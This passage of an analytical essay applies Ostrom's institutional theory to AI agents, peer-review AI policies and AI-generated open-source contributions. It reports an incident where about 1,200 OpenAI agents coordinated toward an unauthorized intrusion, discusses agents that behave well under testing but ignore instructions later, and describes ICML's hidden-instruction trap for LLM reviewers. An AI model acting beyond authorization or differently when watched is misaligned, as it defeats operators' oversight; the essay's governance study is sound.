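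The incident at OpenAI also differs from most of Ostrom's cases, in which fishers and irrigators had to find ways to cooperate. The 1,200 agents cooperated very effectively, but toward something their operator had not authorized. Törnberg therefore separates collective capability, what a group of agents can accomplish, from collective alignment, whether the group keeps to the purposes and limits that people have set. A rule that improves collective capability could damage collective alignment.

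Törnberg presents the principles as propositions to test. Researchers can test them by giving groups of agents the same models and tasks, changing only the rules, and comparing the results. Such a controlled comparison is very difficult with fishing villages. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI research agents that applies five of the principles, but reports no results from it yet.

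### Agents as subjects of institutions

Törnberg assigns responsibility to operators, while *Institutional AI* argues for governing the agents as well. In Ostrom and Sue Crawford's grammar, a norm states what someone must, may or must not do, and a rule adds an "or else", a penalty for disobeying. *Institutional AI* treats training and written instructions as norms. People often obey norms because of conscience, emotion or concern for their reputation, but AI agents may lack any reliable equivalent, and a capable agent might behave well during tests and ignore its instructions later. The paper concludes that penalties should come from outside the agent, so that they don't depend on its motives.

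It proposes a "governance graph", a public map of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the evidence that changes its standing. Software checks the agents' logged actions against published prohibitions, applies the penalties and records every step in a log that nobody can rewrite. Agents can regain full standing through good behavior. If the penalty for an action exceeds what an agent would gain from it, the agent does better by obeying.

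The paper also argues that this approach scales better to large populations. Examining how every pair among 1,000 agents might interact would take 499,500 checks. With this approach, the designers would instead verify the graph once and then monitor the 1,000 agents.

A companion experiment with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, tested the idea in a simulated market where agents compete by choosing how much to sell. Enforced rules reduced collusive market division compared with both no governance and a written prohibition alone. This is some evidence that language-model agents respond to consequences, which is one thing an analyst would want from a participant.

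The theoretical argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose breaking a rule gains an agent 10 and the monitor catches one violation in five. The penalty then has to exceed 50 to deter the agent, but if the operator can replace a penalized agent for 3, no penalty on the agent costs the operator more than 3. The proof also covers only the case where one agent breaks the rules while all the others obey, and agents that collude may gain more by breaking them together. Finally, a fine works only if the agent or its operator makes choices that respond to losing money, but a suspension stops the agent from acting whatever its goals are.

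Almeida and colleagues object to this kind of solution on political grounds, warning that if only algorithms can supervise algorithms, people have less and less room to make decisions. They want people to set and record each agent's objectives and to lead the audits. But they accept that machines make decisions far faster than people can oversee them, which is the main practical argument for automatic enforcement. *Institutional AI* gives human regulators access to the records, so the disagreement is partly about whether reading a log afterwards amounts to control.

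### Two experiments on sharing a limited resource

Two experiments from 2026 put AI agents in something like the position of Ostrom's resource users. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, four copies of one model each ran a household that produced electricity by day and needed more at night. Every round, each agent decided how much surplus to store privately or give to a shared reserve, how much demand to cut and how much to request from the reserve. The agents were told in their prompt that heavy use could reduce what was available later, but they were not instructed to protect the reserve.

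After using their own surplus, the four households together needed 11 kWh a round. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and, like a fish stock, replenished fastest when half full. The researchers varied only the rate of replenishment. They tested three models in ten runs of 24 rounds per condition. Two further checks brought the total to 180 runs. The table gives the average share by which the reserve fell short of the level at which it replenished fastest.

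| Model | Demand 20% below peak replenishment | Demand equal to peak | Demand 10% above peak | Demand 20% above peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs effectively emptied the reserve, although the agents could have avoided this by cutting demand or contributing more. Selfishness alone doesn't explain this, because the researchers calculated that the reserve would survive if purely self-interested households valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, it ran down about as badly as in the experiment. Letting the models reason for longer reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no clear difference to the other two models. The agents' behavior looks like impatience, but the study can't distinguish that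 from misunderstanding how the reserve replenishes or failing to coordinate.

These agents held positions, chose among actions and received less electricity later if they took too much, so they were participants in the sense needed to predict resource use. But they couldn't talk, see who had taken what or change any rule. People in Ostrom's laboratory experiments also overused a resource when they couldn't communicate. Each prompt described the current state but gave no history of contributions and withdrawals, so the agents had little chance to learn as Ostrom's "fallible learners" do. We therefore can't infer from this experiment whether AI agents would organize themselves if they had the means.

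Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents share a resource with room for between one and six of them. The agents ran small language models that might fit on a device without an internet connection. Each agent gained a point for using the resource when there was room or staying away when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point. Johnson ran each version with language models 20 times for 500 rounds, and compared groups that differed in whether they mixed models, learned from results and formed factions.

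When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest group overloaded the resource least. When there was more room, the mixed groups that learned did best and almost never overloaded it. Factions reduced overload when the resource was scarce, because they limited how many agents moved together, but slightly increased it when the resource was plentiful. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical, cheap software, while the same cars sharing five stations should have diverse models that learn.

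The comparison favors the simplest group, however. Its members flipped a weighted coin, and Johnson set the odds to match the capacity, so with two charging stations each car would try to charge two times in seven. In Ostrom's terms, the designer had already imposed a quota on average use. Even so, the calculated chance of those cars overloading the stations is about 32%. The result may reflect the value of an allocation rule as much as the danger of intelligence. Johnson's finding that some agents profit from collective failure also needs careful interpretation, because staying away from an overloaded resource counted as winning. With room for only one agent, the most elaborate group overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time while some of its members won 84.2% of rounds, but those members may not have used it much.

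It is also unclear which part of each agent would be the participant. The language model only predicted the next number in a list of how many agents had recently tried to use the resource. Separate code, which had access to the resource's capacity, turned that prediction into a decision, adjusted the agent's tendency to follow the prediction and sorted agents into factions. Nothing in the model's input indicated any competition. Johnson reports that much larger models, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in the same game, so the small size of the models probably doesn't explain the overloads.

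## Rules on paper and rules in use

In both experiments the rules were part of the software, so every agent followed them. People, however, can adopt a rule and not follow it. Rules on paper are the ones someone has formally adopted, whether or not anyone follows them. Rules in use are the ones people follow and enforce, including the unwritten "dos and don'ts", as Ostrom called them, that people learn in practice. A rule can be both, as when reviewers follow a formal rule to keep submissions confidential.

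The difference between rules on paper and rules in use can change what a model predicts. Suppose the reviewing pool bans AI, so that on paper the effort of preparing an item goes back up to 8 for everyone. If half of the 100 contributors ignore the ban, their effort per item stays at 1 and they submit about 1,960 items in total. An obedient contributor's first item would then bring an expected gain of about 1 for an effort of 8, so the 50 who obey would do best to submit nothing.

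### The institutional grammar

Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, published in 1995, distinguishes norms from rules by breaking a statement about conduct into five elements. The right-hand column below applies the grammar to Policy A, which the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used in 2026 to forbid some of its reviewers from using large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots.

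| Element | Meaning | ICML's Policy A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributes | Whom the statement applies to | Reviewers assigned to Policy A |
| Deontic | Whether they must, may or must not act | Must not |
| Aim | The action or outcome | Use language models |
| Conditions | When, where or how it applies | At any stage of reviewing, except inadvertently through tools such as web search or spelling checkers |
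| Or else | The penalty and who imposes it | The program chairs may act, for example by rejecting the reviewer's own papers |

The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), a later revision, separates the aim from its object, which in this case is language models. It also treats a statement without conditions as always applying.

A statement with only attributes, an aim and conditions describes a shared strategy, such as "Overloaded reviewers ask a language model for help." Adding a deontic makes it a norm, and adding an "or else" as well makes it a rule. McGinnis adds that the "or else" has to make somebody responsible for imposing the penalty, so colleagues' disapproval isn't enough.

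Policy A has all five elements, but the last is weak. A violation "may result in" action, which permits the chairs to punish it but doesn't require them to. The threat to reject a reviewer's papers also means little to a reviewer who has none under consideration.

Policy B, which covered the other reviewers, has a different weakness. It let them use a language model to understand the paper and polish their review, but not to judge the paper. They could ask clarifying questions but couldn't ask for a summary. A reviewer can make both requests in the same private chat, and the finished review may look the same either way.

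In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had reviewed for the conference. Among those under Policy B, 40.7% said they had used a language model to check technical correctness, which the policy neither allowed nor forbade.

### When the person named in the rule no longer does the work

A written rule usually names someone who must act, and its wording can stay the same after that person delegates the work to an AI system. Both ICML policies made reviewers fully responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they used. Knowing who is responsible for a review therefore doesn't tell us whether the reviewer or an AI system formed the opinion in it.

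In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 16.2% of Policy B reviewers said they had used a language model to draft an outline or part of a review, and 14.8% said they had used one to identify strengths or weaknesses, although the policy forbade both. One respondent no longer felt complete ownership of the review, but 82.6% of the reviewers who used AI said they stood behind all their substantive claims. Both can be true, because a reviewer can sincerely endorse a criticism they would never have thought of. But a conference that wanted several independent expert opinions may have received fewer than the number of reviews suggests.

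Delegation can also remove an unwritten rule that a written one depended on. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* points out that peer review relied partly on professional norms of reciprocity and partly on the effort that research took. That effort limited how much anyone could submit, so conferences had less need for a quota. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. AI can't account for all of that growth, since reviewers were already overloaded before language models, but it weakens the limit that effort imposed without anyone changing a written rule.

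### Covert use in peer review

Kim and colleagues compared conference and journal policies from 2025 and 2026 on reviewers' use of language models. The computer-vision conferences CVPR and ECCV banned it in 2026. *Nature* and *PNAS* let reviewers use the models only for help with language. In 2025, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS also let reviewers use them to understand concepts. In 2026, ICLR, another machine-learning conference, required reviewers and authors to disclose any use.

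Even specialists disagree about what these policies allow. Kim and colleagues read ICLR's policy as not forbidding any particular kind of help, whereas *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) lists it among those that allow only polishing.

Researchers and organizers have measured actual AI use with hidden traps, anonymous surveys and software that classifies text as human, mixed or AI-generated. Pangram, the company behind the detector in the table, also published its own analysis of ICLR's papers and reviews.

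| Group | Method and sample | Result | Main source of error | Sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICML 2026, Policy A | Hidden instructions, about 53,000 reviews | 1.5% flagged | Misses anyone who edits out the evidence | 497 papers rejected |
| ICML 2026, Policy A | Anonymous survey, 732 reviewers | 22.5% reported using a language model | Depends on honesty and memory | None |
| ICML 2026, randomly assigned to Policy A | Pangram, 500 reviews | 51.8% mixed or AI-generated | May flag permitted grammar tools | None |
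| ICML 2026, Policy B | Anonymous survey, 425 reviewers | 36.5% reported a forbidden use | Depends on honesty and memory | None |
| ICLR 2026 reviewers | Pangram, all reviews | 21% fully AI-generated | Often counts mixed work as fully AI-generated | Penalties announced for undisclosed use |
| ICLR 2026 authors | Pangram, all available papers | 9% of papers more than half AI-generated | Some AI-generated papers had already been removed | Rejection for extensive undisclosed use |
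| NeurIPS 2026, authors of position papers | Pangram, passages of 100 words | 18.4% of papers rejected for substantial AI use | One author's style may cause repeated errors | 178 papers rejected |

The survey by Kim and colleagues left out reviewers whom ICML had already caught. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the conference caught them. The organizers added text to each paper, invisible to human readers, instructing any language model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a review that contained both had almost certainly come from a language model. A person checked every flagged case, and the chance of even one false accusation was about 1 in 10,000.

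The trap caught 506 reviewers under Policy A. The chairs rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of them. The other 108 weren't reviewing on behalf of a paper still under consideration, but the chairs deleted their flagged reviews. Reviewers under Policy B triggered the trap more often, in 2.9% of about 34,000 reviews, and the chairs took no action. Policy B allowed people to upload papers, so triggering the trap didn't prove a violation.

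The trap probably missed most reviewers who used a language model. About 11,000 reviewers worked under Policy A, so the 506 who were caught made up about 4.6% of them. If 22.5% of the rest also used a language model, as the survey suggests, the trap caught fewer than one user in five.

The grammar helps to explain who would risk it. McGinnis describes a "delta parameter", the satisfaction someone gets from following a norm they have internalized, or the discomfort of breaking it. Suppose using AI saves a reviewer effort worth *g*, breaking the norm costs *δ* in discomfort, and there is a chance *p* of a penalty *F*. The reviewer breaks the rule if

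*g* > *δ* + *pF*

In an invented example, *g* is 5, *δ* is 3 and *F* is 40. Someone who pastes in the AI's text unedited might have an 80% chance of getting caught, which makes the right-hand side 35, so they obey. Someone who rewrites the text might have a 1% chance, which makes it 3.4, so they use the AI, and Policy A is little more than a norm for them. A heavier workload raises *g*, which fits the survey, where people often blamed workload and time pressure for inappropriate use. The reviewers who got caught had presumably not heard of the trap, although it was public for almost the whole review period.

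### What detectors can and can't enforce

Detectors can look for AI use that traps miss, but they sometimes classify reviews that AI only polished as AI-generated. Saha and colleagues took 3,499 reviews written before modern chatbots and produced AI-polished and AI-generated versions, for a total of 50,156 reviews. Pangram classified none of the human reviews as AI-generated, but it misclassified 3.1% of the polished ones. GPTZero misclassified 1.0% of the human reviews and 3.4% of the polished ones. NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had used AI only for polishing, a 3% error rate would have produced more than 2,250 false accusations.

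The same problem affects the ICLR estimate. In the harder of two tests, Pangram classified 92.6% of reviews as fully AI-generated when a language model had expanded them from a human reviewer's main points. Some of the 21% therefore probably contained human judgment. A total ban removes the need to distinguish polishing from writing, but Pangram would still miss about three-quarters of the polished reviews.

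Detector errors probably don't explain why Pangram's figure for Policy A is more than twice the survey's. Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from Grammarly, a writing assistant, on 100 human reviews, and Pangram classified 11 as mixed and none as AI-generated. Even if every reviewer who followed the policy had used Grammarly this way, the resulting errors would account for only a small part of the 51.8%. The survey also overrepresented reviewers who had won awards, but correcting for this raised its figure only to 23.3%. Some people probably didn't admit to using AI even anonymously, so the true rate of violation was probably well above 22.5%.

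Still, Policy A was partly in use. Of reviewers who avoided language models and explained why, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy. Among reviewers whom ICML randomly assigned to a policy, Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews under Policy A as fully human-written, compared with 35.4% under Policy B. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, covert use is better described as a shared strategy than as a norm, because many users seem to have thought it was wrong or weren't sure whether it was.

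Workplaces show a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 48,340 respondents in which roughly half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organization's policy. More than half reported hiding their use and presenting AI output as their own. Concealment interrupts the feedback in Ostrom's framework, because the people who write the rules don't learn what produced the results they see.

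Sanctions are also hard to compare across venues. ICLR (2025) announced punitive measures against authors and reviewers who broke its disclosure policy. ICLR (2026) counted 779 submissions rejected for procedural or content violations, but that total covers more than AI use. The NeurIPS organizers also considered authors' declarations and patterns of submission. Saha and colleagues note that an error rate of 3% per passage would rarely wrongly flag half a paper if the errors were independent, but they have no evidence on whether the errors are independent.

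### When approval becomes a formality

Many AI policies require a "human in the loop", someone who can check the system and intervene. Under a hypothetical hospital rule, a clinician must approve the AI's recommendation before treatment starts, but the clinician can comply just by clicking a button.

*'Team-in-the-loop'*, by Deborah Morgan and colleagues, describes how clinical oversight works in England and Wales. Teams do much of it by asking questions. When a junior doctor proposes a treatment, a consultant asks how they chose it and what they are unsure about. Specialists discuss difficult cases together, and staff check information again when they hand over a patient. One named consultant is responsible for each admitted patient, but colleagues still have their own duties, and professional bodies set standards and investigate failures.

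Suppose the junior doctor's proposal came from an AI system. The consultant can still ask for the reasons, but the junior may only be able to repeat what was on the screen. The consultant then approves the proposal as before, but without testing anyone's reasoning. Morgan and colleagues also warn that people may defer to the system and stop considering alternatives too early. Senior doctors have professional reasons to train juniors, but may have less incentive to supervise software. As in the reviewing pool, AI may take over the tasks that juniors learn from.

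This desk study from 2023–24 draws mainly on academic and policy literature. It makes a good case that a rule naming one human leaves out how oversight works, but it doesn't measure how often AI turns approval into a formality. Morgan and colleagues call for empirical research and acknowledge that questioning is imperfect even without AI, since juniors may be reluctant to challenge a senior colleague.

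Human checking in peer review has been weak too. In an experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted, while GPT-4 could identify some flaws. Of the ICML reviewers who used language models, 83.7% said they had checked the output very or extremely carefully, but nobody observed the checking, and 76.3% also said that AI had saved them time. Researchers could test this fairly by planting errors in the AI's output and counting how many the human approver catches.

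### Observing rules in private chats

Ostrom could visit an irrigation canal and see who opened the gates, but a researcher usually can't watch a reviewer's conversation with a chatbot. Traps and detectors examine only the finished text, so they reveal little about what the person asked for. Surveys can cover reasons and feelings of obligation, but they depend on memory, and 9.7% of ICML reviewers who answered a question about which policy they had been under said they weren't sure.

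NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* allows a closer look at how reviewers use AI. In 2026 the conference is assigning consenting reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. It logs everything they type into its language model and every response, and it replaces their identities with random codes. However, the reviewers are volunteers who know about the logging, and they could still use another chatbot in private.

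Logs of AI agents can be more complete. The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged before the Hugging Face intrusion included shared conventions that went beyond what their operator intended. Those conventions may have been rules in use, although nobody had put them on paper.

Even a complete log is better evidence for some elements of the grammar than for others. It shows what people ask for (the aim) and when (some of the conditions), but it may not show whether they feel obliged to act differently or expect a penalty. To find that out, researchers need to interview people and observe what colleagues and organizers do when they discover a violation.

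*IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for coding institutional statements, treats spoken and observed statements as suitable for coding, as well as written ones. So a researcher could compare "Reviewers must not ask AI for a paper's weaknesses, or the chairs may reject their papers" with "Reviewers ask AI for a paper's weaknesses when they have too little time." The second statement lacks the deontic ("must not") and the "or else" (the possible rejection). Researchers can also apply this method to large collections of written rules.

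### Whether the gap does any harm

Some gaps between the rules on paper and the rules in use may not matter, and ICML's randomized trial supports this view. Kim and colleagues compared papers randomly moved to Policy A with similar papers left under Policy B. The acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and the mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer, and the senior reviewers supervising the process rated them slightly higher. If the ban hardly changed the decisions, breaking it may not have changed them much either.

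But the trial tested the policies, and people used language models under both. In a second comparison, which used reviews of the same papers, the difference in scores was almost zero, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. By Pangram's measure, the policies changed AI use by only 13 percentage points. If they affected scores only through AI use, a language model could have changed an individual score by up to about half a point. With the much larger difference in AI use that the survey found, the limit would be about a tenth of a point. The trial also didn't measure whether reviews were accurate or whether reviewers learned less.

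A gap between written rules and practice can even be useful when it helps rule-makers see that a rule no longer fits. ICML banned language models outright in 2025. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, the organizers surveyed past reviewers before settling on two policies for 2026, and one stated aim was to accommodate how reviewers already worked. Some respondents thought unenforceable limits only punish honest reviewers. Others wanted a complete ban because they expected any permitted use to expand.

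Whether a gap is harmless depends on who was relying on the rule. A reviewer who secretly uses AI to fix grammar probably harms nobody. But authors had specifically required Policy A for 7,041 papers, 29.4% of the main total. If some of them didn't want anyone to put their unpublished work into a language model, a reviewer who did so wronged them even if the score was the same.

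## Seven types of rule as a checklist for what delegation changes

Some things are limited by how hard they are to do, without any written or unwritten rule. Before AI, no rule forbade a stranger to send curl's maintainers fifty security reports in a week, but hardly anyone could have produced that many. Once AI made it easy to produce the reports, the project had no rule to limit them. Ostrom's seven types of rule help an analyst look for such gaps, because each type governs one part of the action situation and has a default that applies when nobody has made a rule.

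The maintainers of the open-source projects that receive AI-written code and bug reports don't use Ostrom's terms, so applying the seven types to these projects is only an illustration.

### The types and their defaults

Ostrom and Crawford classify a rule by the part of the action situation that its aim (the action or outcome it regulates) affects most directly.

| Type of rule | What it sets | Default without a rule | Example in a software project |
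| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Which positions exist, and sometimes how many people hold them | There is one position | Some people are contributors and others are maintainers |
| Boundary | Who may enter or leave a position, and how | Anyone can hold the position | Only people whom a member has approved may submit code |
| Choice (also called authority) | What someone in a position must, may or must not do | Anyone may take any physically possible action | Nobody may have more than three proposals open |
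| Aggregation | How much control each participant has over a decision | People act independently, and physical facts determine how their actions combine | A maintainer must agree before new code goes in |
| Scope | Which outcomes people must, may or must not bring about | Any physically possible outcome may occur | Only flaws that could hurt real users count as vulnerabilities |
| Information | Who tells whom what, and through which channel | Anyone can say anything through any channel they have | Contributors must declare that they used AI |
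| Payoff | The rewards and penalties for actions and outcomes | People keep whatever they can get and defend | Valid reports earn money |

If every part is at its default, people are in what Ostrom calls a Hobbesian state of nature, like the two households in the Snatch Game. Ostrom shows that even simple property rights in that game require seven new rules of four types. For example, the households need a judge and a rule that both sides must agree to an exchange. "Create private property" is therefore too vague to be a recommendation, and so is "keep out AI slop."

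The defaults assume a legal system in which people may do whatever no rule forbids. Open-source projects have usually treated submitting code this way, so anyone could open a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Merging it into the project required permission, which only maintainers had.

### Effort in place of a rule

By default, choice rules allow whatever is physically possible, so people can gain new options without anyone changing a rule. The effort a task takes is a physical condition, but it can have the effect of a rule, as it once did for conference submissions. Several maintainers describe it that way. *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs* (2026) quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, as writing that for over 20 years the effort of understanding a project's code "naturally filtered out" many poor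 contributions. GitHub, which hosts many projects' code, makes the same point about "friction" in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. It adds that friction also kept out people with good ideas, and that many projects had worked hard to reduce it.

The effort of contributing had a little of the same effect as each of the seven types of rule. Understanding the code took skill, which limited who took part (boundary), and time, which limited how much each person submitted (choice). A detailed report was evidence that its author understood the problem (information), and because it took hours to produce, a baseless one was a poor use of time (payoff). Careful reporters checked a flaw before writing it up, so two people had judged it real by the time the report was confirmed (aggregation). People mostly reported problems they had run into, which kept attention on flaws that affected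 users (scope). Someone who had written a change could usually answer questions about it, as reviewers expected of a contributor (position).

Many of the rules had always been missing from these projects, so their defaults already applied before AI arrived. The effort involved had kept the missing rules from mattering.

Curl's record suggests that effort controlled the quality and quantity of reports separately. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports Stenberg's estimate that about one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability, and that this had fallen to one in 20 or 30. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 2026 the confirmed share was back at 15–16%, but reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. The table rounds these figures and sets the earlier volume at 100.

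| | Before 2025 | 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Share confirmed | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 16 | 10 | 64 |
| Reports read for each one confirmed | 6 | 20 | 6 |

Better tools had restored the quality of reports, but the old limit on their number was still gone. Reviewers wasted no more time per real flaw than before AI, but they had four times as many real flaws to fix and announce. A rule that only screened out bad reports could no longer help much.

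### Payoff and information rules at curl

Curl's bounty paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. If a report of a minor flaw had a 5% chance of success, it was worth $25 on average to its sender. Using invented times, that is $1.25 an hour for someone who spends 20 hours on the report, but $100 an hour for someone who has an AI system write it in 15 minutes. The bounty had begun to reward guessing even though its terms had not changed. When curl ended it, the project said that bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

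The effect of this change is hard to judge because curl moved its reporting from the platform HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. In a weekly update on February 12, Stenberg (2026) wrote that reports had become less frequent but that some slop was still arriving. In March curl returned to HackerOne without the bounty, and a large number of good reports replaced the junk. When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that the project had changed nothing and the tools had changed. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Node, had seen no comparable rise in reports in 2025, so money alone doesn't explain the original surge at curl either.

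Curl still seems to get real findings. The bounty brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between April 2019 and January 2026. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by November curl had confirmed 81 in 2026 alone, most of them after the payments stopped.

One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying back $20 if it was right. A reporter would need a 50% chance of success to break even. At the 16% success rate of April 2026, reporters would lose an average of $6.80 per report, so the charge would deter many of the people who were finding real flaws, unless they cared more about the credit than the money. Curl had already decided against charging, partly because international payments and refunds would create more work and partly because a fee would keep out some people with valid reports.

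Information rules had even less effect at curl. A polished report was no longer evidence of understanding. One report from May 2025 concerned a function that didn't exist in curl and included a convincing but fake debugging session. Stenberg added a question to the reporting form about whether the sender had used AI. Brockmeier recounts that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it.

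People had little reason to be honest, because admitting to AI use invited suspicion and perhaps a ban, while concealing it usually went unpunished. A disclosure rule therefore depends on payoffs. Either concealment has to carry an enforceable penalty, or honesty has to have few drawbacks. Cabunoc Mayes, writing on GitHub's blog, favors the second approach and treats disclosure as context that helps a reviewer decide what to ask. The Processing Foundation has added a checkbox for AI use, and the Linux distribution Fedora adopted a light disclosure policy after months of discussion.

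Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. By April 2026 almost every report to curl used AI to some degree. If 95% of reports do, a reviewer learns almost nothing from a truthful "yes". It would be more useful to know whether a person has understood the flaw, and curl later asked reporters to begin with a short explanation they have written themselves. Some projects, such as scikit-learn and Processing, also give information to contributors' AI agents. They keep a file called AGENTS.md with instructions such as checking whether someone is already working on an issue. This moves some of the work of gathering context from the reviewer to the contributor's tools.

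### Vouching and closed doors

Stenberg also tried banning people who sent AI-generated reports, but they could open new accounts the next day. The ban was a boundary rule, and enforcing it required knowing who was behind each account.

Hashimoto's answer was Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people whom a trusted member has approved. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that it keeps one list of approved and blocked contributors, and that projects can combine their lists. Vouch handles new accounts better than bans do because every new account starts without approval, but this also blocks honest newcomers until someone approves them. Vouch also splits the single position of "outsider" into vouched, unvouched and denounced. If projects accept each other's lists, one careless approval can let someone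 contribute to many projects.

The drawing tool tldraw went further in January 2026, announcing that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. In the notice, quoted in Open Source Ready's *Death by a Thousand AI Pull Requests*, Ruiz complained that many contributions were formally correct but came with misleading context, and that contributors hardly ever followed up. AI authorship wasn't the reason for the change, since Ruiz (2026) says in *Stay away from my trash!* that tldraw's own developers use AI and that the project already accepted AI-written code. In the past, most people who could write correct code could also discuss it. AI let people submit correct code without that ability, so the code no longer showed whether its sender could do the rest of a contributor's job.

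Ruiz expected to have to defend the decision but found that most people supported it, and tldraw confirmed the policy five months later, according to Latent Space. The browser project Ladybird stopped taking public pull requests on June 5, as Shigeoka (2026) reports in *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*. Hashimoto expects large open-source projects to close completely to outside contributions. The support for tldraw is good evidence that closing relieves maintainers, but weaker evidence of what a project loses, because nobody sees the contributions people would have made.

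In February GitHub began letting every project limit pull requests to its collaborators or turn them off. *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* calls this a "kill switch" and cites one maintainer's estimate that only one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. If that is roughly right, either restriction spares reviewers nine bad AI-generated pull requests for every good one it blocks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a bad one takes to reject and how valuable the good one is.

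None of these measures adds reviewers. A position rule can create more places for reviewers, but a project still needs people qualified to fill them. The developers of the game engine Godot blame much of their backlog on having few people qualified to review code, and say that AI has made this older problem worse.

### Limits on how much people may send

A choice rule can restrict what people do in a project without restricting who may take part. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes a setting that caps how many pull requests an outsider may have open in a project at once. Maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them any further powers. GitHub in effect treats an AI agent as its user's tool, since pull requests the agent opens count toward the user's limit. Running more agents therefore doesn't raise that limit.

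Unlike a monthly quota, a cap on open requests adjusts to the reviewers' speed. Suppose a project allows two open requests per person and takes ten days to decide on each. A contributor who waits for every decision can send six in a 30-day month. If the reviewers slow down and take 30 days, the same contributor can send only two. Under a quota of six a month, the contributor could still send all six, and the other four would join the backlog. The cap also gives contributors a reason to choose their best work, because a weak request takes the place of a better one.

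The maintainers GitHub quotes are pleased with the limit. One at AutoGPT said it had made the team want to review pull requests again, and one at the software installer Homebrew said it keeps outside contributions at a level the project can handle. GitHub chose these quotations for an article about its own product, and the article gives no figures for backlogs or review times. Its main statistic is that merged pull requests rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million. Since projects accepted all of these, the increase is evidence of growth but doesn't show that junk submissions rose.

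The cap applies to each project separately, so someone who opens one pull request in each of 300 projects never reaches a limit of two. GitHub says it is exploring controls that work across projects. Using additional accounts would also get around the cap, as it would with the quota in the reviewing-pool model.

### Who decides, and what counts

Outsiders still can't merge their own code without a maintainer's agreement. AI has not changed this aggregation rule, which has protected projects from a great deal of bad code. But the rule also put pressure on reviewers, because their approval was the only obstacle left after all the earlier ones disappeared.

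An aggregation rule also has to settle what happens when people don't reach a decision. Ostrom describes experiments on allocating airport landing slots in which everyone had to agree. The results depended heavily on whether disagreement would preserve the existing shares, assign slots at random or take them from whoever had the most. In many software projects, a pull request that nobody decides on stays open, and the number of open ones at Godot has become a running joke. When tldraw began closing outsiders' pull requests automatically, the default for those requests changed from staying open to being rejected.

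Curl tried to bring more people into its decisions. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can comment on whether a problem is real and how serious it is. Curl had also signed up for OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source code for flaws. The first large test of public reporting came on November 5, when the service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg credits the project's own maintainers with working through the reports, so his account gives little sign that the public did much of the work.

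The 45 reports also tested a change of scope. AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into, and curl had begun to demand more before it called something a vulnerability. It confirmed five of the 45 (11%) as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, up from about 43% of reports earlier in the year. Stenberg thinks the service labels things as vulnerabilities too readily, but curl's stricter standard must also account for some of the difference.

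Narrowing the scope saved curl part of the work. It had to write five security advisories instead of 45, but 41 of the reports described something that needed fixing, and eleven of those bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote.

Scope rules, which govern outcomes, may become more attractive as people delegate more. Ostrom notes that regulators often find it easier to check whether someone took a forbidden action than to measure results. With AI-written code, results can be easier to check, because a reviewer can't see how a contributor produced a change but can run it and test what it does.

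### How one rule affects the others

Ostrom's example of a rule with wide effects is New York's requirement that every taxi display a permit called a medallion. It is a boundary rule, but limiting the number of medallions also raises the cost of entering the trade, the income of those already in it and passengers' waiting times.

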